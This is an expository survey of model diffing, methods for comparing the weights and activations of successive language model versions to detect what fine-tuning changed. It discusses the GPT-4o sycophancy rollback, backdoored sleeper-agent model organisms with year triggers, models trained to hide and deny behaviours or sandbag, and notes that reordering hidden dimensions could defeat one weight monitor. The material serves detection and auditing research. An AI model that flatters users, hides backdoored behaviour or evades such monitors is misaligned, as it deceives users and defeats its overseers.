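# Model diffing: comparing the internal representations of successive versions of a language model

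## What is compared when two versions of a model are compared

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a language model to find out what training changed. Researchers examine the numbers that make up each version, or the numbers each version computes as it processes text. Suppose a company's written rules for its chatbot include "do not deceive the user", and the company retrains the model without changing that rule. The old version treated flattery as deception, so it told the owner of a weak business plan about the gap in the budget. The new version still states no outright falsehoods, but it praises the plan. Comparing the written rules would not reveal this change because the wording is the same, and a behavioural test would reveal it only if somebody had thought to include a similar case.

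Something close to this happened in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages such sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the shift to training. Several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. The case only partly matches that of the imagined company, because OpenAI's account concerns the model's behavior and does not establish that the model had come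 to apply the Spec's sentence differently.

OpenAI's prepared tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company launched anyway. Researchers on model diffing now cite the episode as one that their methods might have caught. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask whether they would have in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* and answer "maybe". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) write in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour. Neither team compared the two GPT-4o versions, so this remains a conjecture. Anthropic also warns that a single diff can surface thousands of features found in only one of the models. Even if a diff had revealed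 the sycophancy, somebody would have had to pick it out of a long list and then persuade a company that had already overruled its own testers.

### The analogy with software

A programmer reviewing a new version of a large program reads the diff, the list of lines that changed, and skips the rest. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) suggest reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by comparing it with a version already in use. They credit the idea to the Clarity team, an interpretability group at OpenAI, in 2018. An early public account is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post about the thinking of the team's leader. It says an overseer could use such comparisons to follow how a model changes during training. The team was also playing an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered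 a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second had to identify the alteration from the network's internals without seeing its errors.

A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous corpus, which yields the base model, and then fine-tunes it on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Fine-tuning uses far less computation and has narrower aims, so Dumas and colleagues expect its effects to be easier to understand than a whole model. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as sycophancy, also emerge during fine-tuning. Unlike a changed line of code, a changed number inside a neural network means nothing by itself, so most of the work in model diffing goes into finding units of comparison that a person can read.

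### Weights, activations and features

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The vector at a given layer for a given token is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that Dumas and colleagues studied, an activation consists of 2,304 numbers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

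$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of attention and perceptron in layer $k$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Take the word "bank" in "she rowed to the bank" and in "she walked into the bank". The weights are identical in both cases and so is the word's own starting vector, but attention adds something from "rowed" in one sentence and from "walked" in the other, and the activations drift apart.

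A single one of the 2,304 positions often responds to several unrelated things, so most positions do not stand for one concept. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or fixed patterns across many positions at once. With only two positions, a feature might be the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly the feature is present in an activation, researchers multiply the two position by position and add the results. The activation (3, 4) scores 5, and the activation (4, −3) scores 0. This approach assumes that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, since models represent some concepts along curved surfaces or across several interacting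 subspaces.

Models also seem to have more features than positions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three will fit if they are 120 degrees apart. They then interfere with each other, so an activation of strength 1 along one reads as −0.5 along each of the others. A model can still work despite this interference if few features are active at a time, and in thousands of dimensions a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular. Representing more features than positions in this way is called superposition. It is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise without it.

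The standard tool for pulling superposed features apart is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per active feature, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

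where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding and the second penalises using many features or strong ones; $\lambda$ sets the balance. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the strongest few, say 100. Nobody tells the network which concepts to find. Researchers label a feature afterwards from the texts on which it is strongest, and the labels can be quite specific. One feature that Dumas and colleagues found in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a related method, reaches about 48 on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the statement that it is in Paris.

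A label of this kind rests on correlation, so researchers test what a feature does by interfering with it. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as it runs. Dumas and colleagues did this with features specific to the chat model, which then gave refusals when asked how to make cheese, one of which cited harmful stereotypes. Researchers can also ablate the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it. Neither test is conclusive, because a model that behaves the same after an ablation may carry the same information in another way, and a direction that steers well may affect several features at once.

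### Measuring a difference in output, and planting one

Comparisons of internals need a check against what the models actually produce. A language model's output at each step is a probability for every possible next token, and the common measure of how far two models disagree at that step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens $v$. Say a user asks whether to resign tonight. The older version gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word of its answer, and the newer version gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new version from the old is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. Identical predictions would give 0. The measure is not symmetric (in the other direction the result is 0.51), so a careful report states which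 model comes first. *Diff Mining*, a method from 2026, starts one step earlier: *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into these probabilities.

A high divergence shows where two models differ, but not what the difference is about. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a method based on KL divergence, among others, and found that it located points where the models differed, but that the differences it surfaced were mostly low-level formatting.

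It is hard to check whether a diffing method has found the right differences between commercial models, because the true differences are rarely known. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models fine-tuned on purpose to have a known unusual property. A sleeper agent, for example, behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023, and then follows a hidden harmful policy. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can also make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on ten organisms, including models with planted false facts. The underlying models had between 1 and 9 billion weights, so success on them is little direct evidence that the method works on the largest systems.

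One model organism in the study by Kempf and colleagues gives a fair reason to compare models' internals. It was a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues compared only its outputs with those of the original model, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Neither of their two main methods found the assumption, and few of the prompts gave the model occasion to reveal it. Both methods did report shorter and worse answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The researchers think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, though they did not try this.

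### Which versions, and which parts of them

Most published work compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. For the company with the unchanged rule, this comparison is too broad because it includes everything that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and a shift in one principle would be one difference among thousands. A narrower option is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in one training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used diffing methods to track how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison between a released model and its successor matters most to users, as with GPT-4o. If the successor has a new architecture, its activations may have a different length, so researchers can't subtract one model's activations from the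 other's. Crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, can avoid this problem.

A researcher can compare the weights, activations or learned features of two versions of a model. Subtracting one set of weights from the other requires no text and covers every change that training made, but it yields billions of small, unlabeled numbers. To compare activations, a researcher runs both models on the same text and looks for differences between their vectors, so the result depends on the text. For example, prompts that don't ask for an honest opinion are unlikely to reveal a change in flattery.

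Older work on activations mostly measured how similar two whole networks were. Canonical correlation analysis, which researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, finds combinations of one model's activations that rise and fall with combinations of the other's, and summarises the match in a score. Model stitching feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another, through a translation layer, to test whether the combined network still works. These methods were suited to studying whether separately trained networks converge on similar representations, but they do not suit the company's question, because a similarity of 0.98 could reflect either a harmless change of format everywhere or a serious change on one prompt in a thousand.

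Comparing learned features could produce a list that a person can read, provided that the dictionary is faithful to the model. Barez and colleagues' definition of the differences to look for includes features that only one model has and features that both have but use differently. Some evidence suggests that the second kind matters a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely carried over to its fine-tuned versions, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of the representational structure in place. For models trained to reason at length before answering, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that training may teach them when to use mechanisms the base model already has. If so, fine-tuning may change little, but a list of new features may miss what it does change. The company's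 two chatbots, for example, could share every feature for deception and for praise, and differ only in whether the deception features become active when the model is about to offer praise.

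## Comparing the weights

If the company's two chatbots share every feature and differ only in when their deception features become active, the cause still has to lie in the weights, because training changed nothing else. The most direct comparison is therefore subtraction. For each weight matrix, a researcher computes

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}.$$

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into the output $Wa$, so on the same input the two versions' outputs differ by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W$ is the difference between their matrices. (In a running model, changes to earlier layers also change the inputs to later layers, so the total effect is more than one matrix product.) The formula holds for every input, so whatever makes the new chatbot praise a weak business plan is somewhere in the weight differences, even if no tester ever types in a business plan.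 It is hard to find because there are billions of weights.

### When a change acts and what it writes

The simplest weight difference is the product of two vectors, $\Delta W = u v^\top$, a table in which each entry is one number from $u$ times one number from $v$. Applied to an input $a$, it adds $(v \cdot a)\,u$ to the output. Let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The input (1, 0) gives $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6$, so the output gains $0.6u$. The input (0.8, −0.6) gives $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the output gains nothing, however large $u$ is. So $v$ determines which inputs trigger the change, and the change always adds a multiple of $u$. In the company's chatbot, $v$ might match activations in which the model is about to judge the user's own work, and $u$ might push the answer towards praise.

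Training produces pieces of this kind. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) derive this in *Watch the Weights* for a matrix that receives the same input $v$ at every step. Each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by a multiple of $g_t v^\top$, where $g_t$ is the direction in which the output should move at step $t$. Because $v$ stays the same, the steps add up to a single product of two vectors. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so the difference is a sum of many such products.

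Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes any matrix apart into a tidy sum of this form:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

All the vectors have length one, the $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest and give the strength of each piece. The number of pieces with non-zero strength is the rank of the matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, limits this rank in advance. The developer keeps the old matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product $BA$ is the difference. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers often publish only these thin matrices as an "adapter" that anybody can add to the original model.

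A single piece may not correspond to one thing the model learned. Suppose that training made two equally strong changes with perpendicular outputs, one acting on the direction (1, 0) and the other on (0.6, 0.8). Those two directions are not perpendicular, but the decomposition must return perpendicular ones, so it gives roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), each a blend of the two real changes. The effect of a piece depends on the model's activations as well as its singular value. A piece with singular value 5 does nothing if the activations have no component along its $v$, while a piece with singular value 0.1 adds 10 to the output when an activation reaches 100 along its $v$.

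### Adding and subtracting whole differences

The first widespread use of weight differences did not try to read them at all. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of a version fine-tuned on some task and called the result a task vector, $\tau$. They then edited models by arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau,$$

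where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model and $\lambda$ is a scale that the researcher chooses. Adding two task vectors gave a model that could do both tasks, and subtracting one served to suppress what the fine-tuning had taught. Analogies worked too. In the notation of *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a task that is to $A$ as $B$ is to $C$ gets the vector $\tau_A + (\tau_B - \tau_C)$. One might build a classifier for restaurant reviews, say, from a classifier for book reviews plus the difference between a model of restaurant text and a model of book text.

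It is not obvious why adding task vectors works, since a network is far from linear and summing two sets of weights need not sum the behavior of the two models. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation, which is that the internal features of a model with both task vectors are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one each.

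In model diffing, setting the scale $\lambda$ to 0 gives the old model and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Values above 1 exaggerate the change, and values below 0 reverse it. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) scaled weight differences by factors between 0.7 and 1.3, a range they chose so that the models would keep their fine-tuned behaviour without degrading. Varying $\lambda$ shows that a behaviour came in with the update, but it can't separate that behaviour from everything else in the update. If the company subtracted the whole difference between its chatbots, it would get the old chatbot back. To subtract only the flattery, it would need a task vector for flattery, and someone would have to suspect flattery before making one.

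This kind of arithmetic also requires the two models to have the same architecture and, in practice, a common ancestor, so that a given position in a matrix plays the same role in both. Reordering a perceptron's neurons, along with all their connections, leaves its computation unchanged but makes $\Delta W$ enormous. Two models trained from separate random starts differ in this way and in many others, so comparing them requires other methods. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could defeat their technique by reordering a model's hidden dimensions, though the sudden increase in the size of the difference would reveal the reordering.

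### Watching the largest directions

That technique, WeightWatch, looks for behaviours that nobody suspected in advance. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the two matrices that write into the residual stream, at the ends of the attention module and the perceptron. They decompose the difference between the two models' versions of each matrix and keep the top 20 output-side vectors $u_i$. They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each vector and the activations (1 means they point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). If a later input produces a similarity outside a recorded range, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range.

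After $n-1$ ordinary conversations, the next ordinary one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new low on a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. This assumes that users keep asking the same sorts of things.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which drop their refusals when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. False alarms stayed below 1% in all nine set-ups. They report detection rates of 93% to 100%, but their results include one set-up with a rate of only 66.7%, or 27.3% if the monitor had to decide before the model began its answer. They attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and so also appeared in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained that model with unusual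 trigger words, the rates rose to 69.7% and 52.5%, so the original trigger words seem to explain only part of the shortfall. On models that developers had trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one case and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks in a third.

Backdoors suit this method because ordinary traffic never contains the trigger, so the activations jump when it appears. A chatbot that has started to praise weak business plans would also do so in ordinary conversations, so its flattery would become part of the normal range. The researchers' second use of the same directions is more relevant to this kind of change. They ran a million conversations through three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring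 conversations for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise them in at most ten words. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. When the researchers gave the three models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

This is a real but modest discovery from weights, and it shows the limits of their advantage over other methods. The weight difference covers all inputs, but labelling its directions still requires text, and the researchers note that such an audit can't find a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the conversations. Many labels were also vague. The word "multilingual" appeared in between 47% and 67% of the summaries, depending on the model, which suggests either that the directions mix many things or that GPT-5.1 had too little information to be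 specific. For OLMo, whose training data is public, no direction had a political label, although political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning examples. Three directions had labels for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the examples. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour, but the result would be the same if the method had missed a change.

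### Whether reinforcement learning leaves a compact difference

A monitor that keeps only 20 of the thousands of directions in each matrix relies on training to concentrate its changes in a few directions. LoRA guarantees this. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to imitate, is a harder case. It matters because the GPT-4o update involved a new reward.

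Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined seven algorithms and ten models and found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves just 5% to 15% of the weights unchanged. An update that changes few weights can still have high rank. For example, changing every diagonal entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters only 0.1% of its entries, but the update can have rank 1,000, whereas an update of the form $uv^\top$ can alter every entry and has rank one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all the updates were close to full rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise reports that when models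 are trained on answers that a program can check, the first singular value of $\Delta W$ stands out, but the many small ones together account for almost all of the update's total size.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared the strongest singular directions of weight matrices before and after training, including in two Qwen3-14B models trained by different methods to the same level in mathematics. Reinforcement learning barely rotated those directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them substantially more. *ISO* (2026) found that the singular values also stay nearly fixed under reinforcement learning, so the model must learn through rotations of the singular directions, even if they are slight.

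Commercial models usually go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and *GRRR* (2026) separates their contributions. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the size of the combined update, and the small addition from reinforcement learning pointed in an almost perpendicular direction. The angle alone is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space of millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The sizes matter more in practice, because somebody who subtracts the base model from the finished chatbot and looks at the largest directions will mostly see the effects of supervised fine-tuning. To find what a new reward did, they should instead subtract the checkpoint saved just before that reward was introduced.

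It may still be possible to detect the effects of reinforcement learning from the largest directions. Five of the models Zhong and Raghunathan tested were backdoored through poisoned rewards, and the monitor still flagged 99.8% of the triggers. In one of those models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it ranked twelfth in its matrix, so a search of only the top ten would have missed it.

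### Having a model describe its own difference

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe how fine-tuning had changed it. They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a small model, each with a rank-one update that made it bring up one topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt opened with a certain code. They then trained a single extra LoRA adapter on 4,660 of the copies so that it would make any copy it was added to correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

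A judge model scored the answers for the 100 held-out copies from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another model instead guessed the topic from a copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions, the score was 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was a kind of invisible character not included in its training.

The adapter could not name the triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained it to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, about what guessing would achieve. In terms of the rank-one example, the adapter could report $u$ but not $v$. Goel and colleagues suspect that working back from a learned detector to the input that activates it is a harder problem. The triggers are what matter most to the company, because a changed reading of "do not deceive the user" is largely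 a change in which cases the model treats as covered. The adapter also barely transferred to other tasks. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on copies fine-tuned on news stories, while an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much better results by using a 70-billion-weight Llama model and training the adapter on hundreds of copies with far more varied behaviours. They also added a stage that taught the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery, all trained to deny them. An automated investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour in its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter still had trouble with triggers. On nine models trained to comply with harmful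 requests written in cipher, it revealed the compliance in seven at least once but never mentioned the cipher. On a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward system, it revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours but not their common aim.

False reports are also a serious problem. The adapter tends to report nonexistent behaviours when it is applied to a model that has none of those in the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues found that it reported that a model was hiding its abilities in 33.0% of answers from two models that were doing so, and in 15.8% of answers from models that were not.

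It is also unclear how much these adapters interpret the weight difference $\Delta W$ rather than the fine-tuned model's activations, a question Goel and colleagues leave open. The adapters run inside the fine-tuned model and process its activations, but they never receive $\Delta W$ directly as input. Shenoy and colleagues found that even adding one fixed vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports, so the model may already encode much of the description in a usable form and need only a simple intervention to report it.

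The weakness comes partly from having so few fine-tuned models to learn from. Boëlle and colleagues trained an adapter of this type on 520 models, but it memorised them within about 300 steps, after which its results on AuditBench got worse. To get more training examples, they used task arithmetic, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models to blend their behaviours and pairing the result with a combined description. This raised the share of correct self-reports by 4.7 percentage points, which their relative figures imply was a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. Averaging can't create behaviours that no model in the pool has. They also still consider the step from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning hard.

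A further limitation of nearly all these tests is that the researchers planted the change and then asked about it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested changes that may have been unintended. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had published for their own purposes, ran 1,523 harmful requests through the resulting models, and measured whether each model had become safer or riskier than the original in 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained adapters to report the shift, including a new design that handles the original model's output and the fine-tuning's contribution separately.

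When both the model and the categories were new to it, the new design gave the right direction 56.3% of the time on Qwen3-14B, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer. On Gemma 3 12B, it scored 51.9%, compared with 51.0% for the same baseline. When only the categories were new, a simple classifier trained on the models' activations did better on average than either adapter. Since the correct answers came from running the same prompts through both versions, the adapters learned only from shifts that a behavioural test had already measured.

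## Comparing activations directly

An activation difference is the effect of a weight difference on a particular text. To measure it, a researcher subtracts the old version's activations at one layer from the new version's on the same text:

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{after}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{\ell,j},$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $j$ is the token's position in the text. This requires no training and no list of suspected behaviours, but it yields a vector for every token, and each vector mixes changes that appear on any text with changes specific to this one. Averaging over many texts helps to separate them. Suppose activations had only two numbers and three texts gave differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) at their third token. The average is (2, 0). What the three texts share survives, and the rest cancels out.

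If the texts are random web pages, the average activation difference mostly reflects what training added regardless of what the text is about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that for models with narrow fine-tuning, this average is often enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning.

### The Activation Difference Lens

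Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. They then average the difference between the two models' activations at each position, which gives five vectors that they interpret in two ways.

The first is to turn each vector into words. The logit lens takes the difference from the middle layer and applies the model's own last step, which normally converts a final activation into a score for every token. Patchscope instead uses a prompt that repeats several words, each with an arrow between its two copies, and ends with a question mark. The researchers insert the difference, suitably scaled, at the last token. The model continues the pattern of repetition, so it predicts a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. Patchscope worked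 better than the logit lens. At the best of the five positions, a grader model judged between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning.

The second is steering. The researchers add a multiple of the difference at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 harmless requests, and look for the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, began its steered answer with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

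To test whether such results are informative to someone who doesn't already know what the fine-tuning was for, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the tokens and a steered and an unsteered answer to each request, with no hint about the subject of the fine-tuning. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could also send prompts. A grader model that had been given the actual purpose scored each description from 1 to 5.

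The test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six had learned a word-guessing game called Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The last had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

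| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or more | Organisms with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is impressive, but a grade of 2 requires little. For a false-fact organism, the agent had to name the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required particular false claims. For a bad-advice organism, it had to identify either the subject or that the advice was bad. For Taboo, it had to give an answer roughly related to the secret word. An agent at this level could tell the company that its new chatbot had been trained on something to do with business plans, but might not notice that the chatbot now praises weak ones. The 30% is a closer measure of what the company needs, and it is still far better than the chat-only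 agents' result.

### A constant bias

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why five tokens of a random web page are enough to reveal that a model was fine-tuned on cake baking. Every document in the fine-tuning set is about the same topic, so the model can predict the documents better by representing that topic all the time, and nothing in the data penalizes it for doing so.

They tested this by undoing the change along a single direction. In each of the fine-tuned model's activations, they replaced the component along the average difference with the corresponding component of the original model's activation. If that direction is (1, 0), the fine-tuned activation is (5, 3) and the original one is (2, 4), the result is (2, 3). This made all three models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text,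 as expected if the bias was overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing components along unrelated directions made it worse by about as much.

The researchers caution against reading too much into this success. When they applied the method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, they found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a broader domain fell in between. A narrow last stage of training can also hide the effects of earlier stages. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training, so the difference included both chat training and fine-tuning. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, because the small fine-tuning stage dominated the much larger chat training stage.

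Averaging may also miss the change at the company with the unchanged rule. A changed reading of "do not deceive the user" should matter mainly when the model is about to say something misleading. If it adds a vector of length 10 to the activations on one text in a thousand and nothing on the rest, its contribution to the average has length 0.01. The first five tokens are also unlikely to show the change, because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, and the user won't have presented a business plan by then. The company could average over requests for feedback instead, but it would only know to do so if it already suspected flattery.

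Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the bias. Minder and colleagues held the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added up to twice as many web pages. One page for every ten documents was enough to make the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, whose traces disappeared with the smallest addition of web pages. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

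The warning applies to other methods too. Kassem and colleagues also tested their crosscoder on model organisms made by narrow fine-tuning, and Goel and colleagues used narrow fine-tuning to produce the thousands of small updates in their study. A method that succeeds on such models may be detecting a trace that ordinary post-training would not leave.

### Learning features from the differences

Averaging the activation differences across texts discards any change that is rare or points in different directions on different texts. A sparse autoencoder trained on the individual differences can instead learn a separate feature for a change that appears on only one text in a thousand.

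Dumas and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on the activation differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To test whether its features accounted for the models' behaviour, they added its reconstruction of the differences to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. For the baseline, they used the base model's activations with nothing added. If the baseline's divergence were 1 and adding the reconstruction reduced it to 0.12, the autoencoder would have recovered 88% of the gap.

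The autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 88%, compared with 60% for that of a crosscoder trained on the same two models. The part the autoencoder failed to rebuild recovered only 30% by itself, while the crosscoder's errors recovered 60%, as much as its reconstruction. (The shares need not add up to 100% because the later layers are not linear.) An autoencoder with only 2,304 features still recovered 82%, so a larger dictionary does not explain the result. The comparison does favour the autoencoder in one respect, because it has to rebuild only the difference, which is what the test uses, while the crosscoder has to rebuild both models' activations in full.

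Subtraction also discards information. A feature that goes from 0 to 1 and a feature that goes from 5 to 6 produce the same difference, so the autoencoder alone cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses more. This loss may be acceptable if the goal is to detect a change in how the model interprets a principle. If both chatbots have the same deception features but use them on different occasions, the change will still appear in the differences, provided that the text includes an occasion where their use differs.

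Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the approach on a change in behavior that depends on the input. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He scored each feature on how well its strongest activations picked out the 2024 prompts, with 1 being perfect. In the layer he mainly studied, the best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

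The 0.40 is in fact the highest score the set-up allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 samples, which is 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With precision 1 and recall 0.25, the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold explains part of the result, including the absence of false alarms. Even so, the feature's 125 strongest activations all fell on prompts with the trigger, and no crosscoder feature came close in most of the layers he tried. But he found this feature among 30,720 by using labels for which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know about the year would not have had those labels, so the experiment shows that the change was in the dictionary but not how an auditor would find it. Kumar also used an older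 type of crosscoder with known defects, and he expects that a newer one might narrow the gap.

### Putting differences into words

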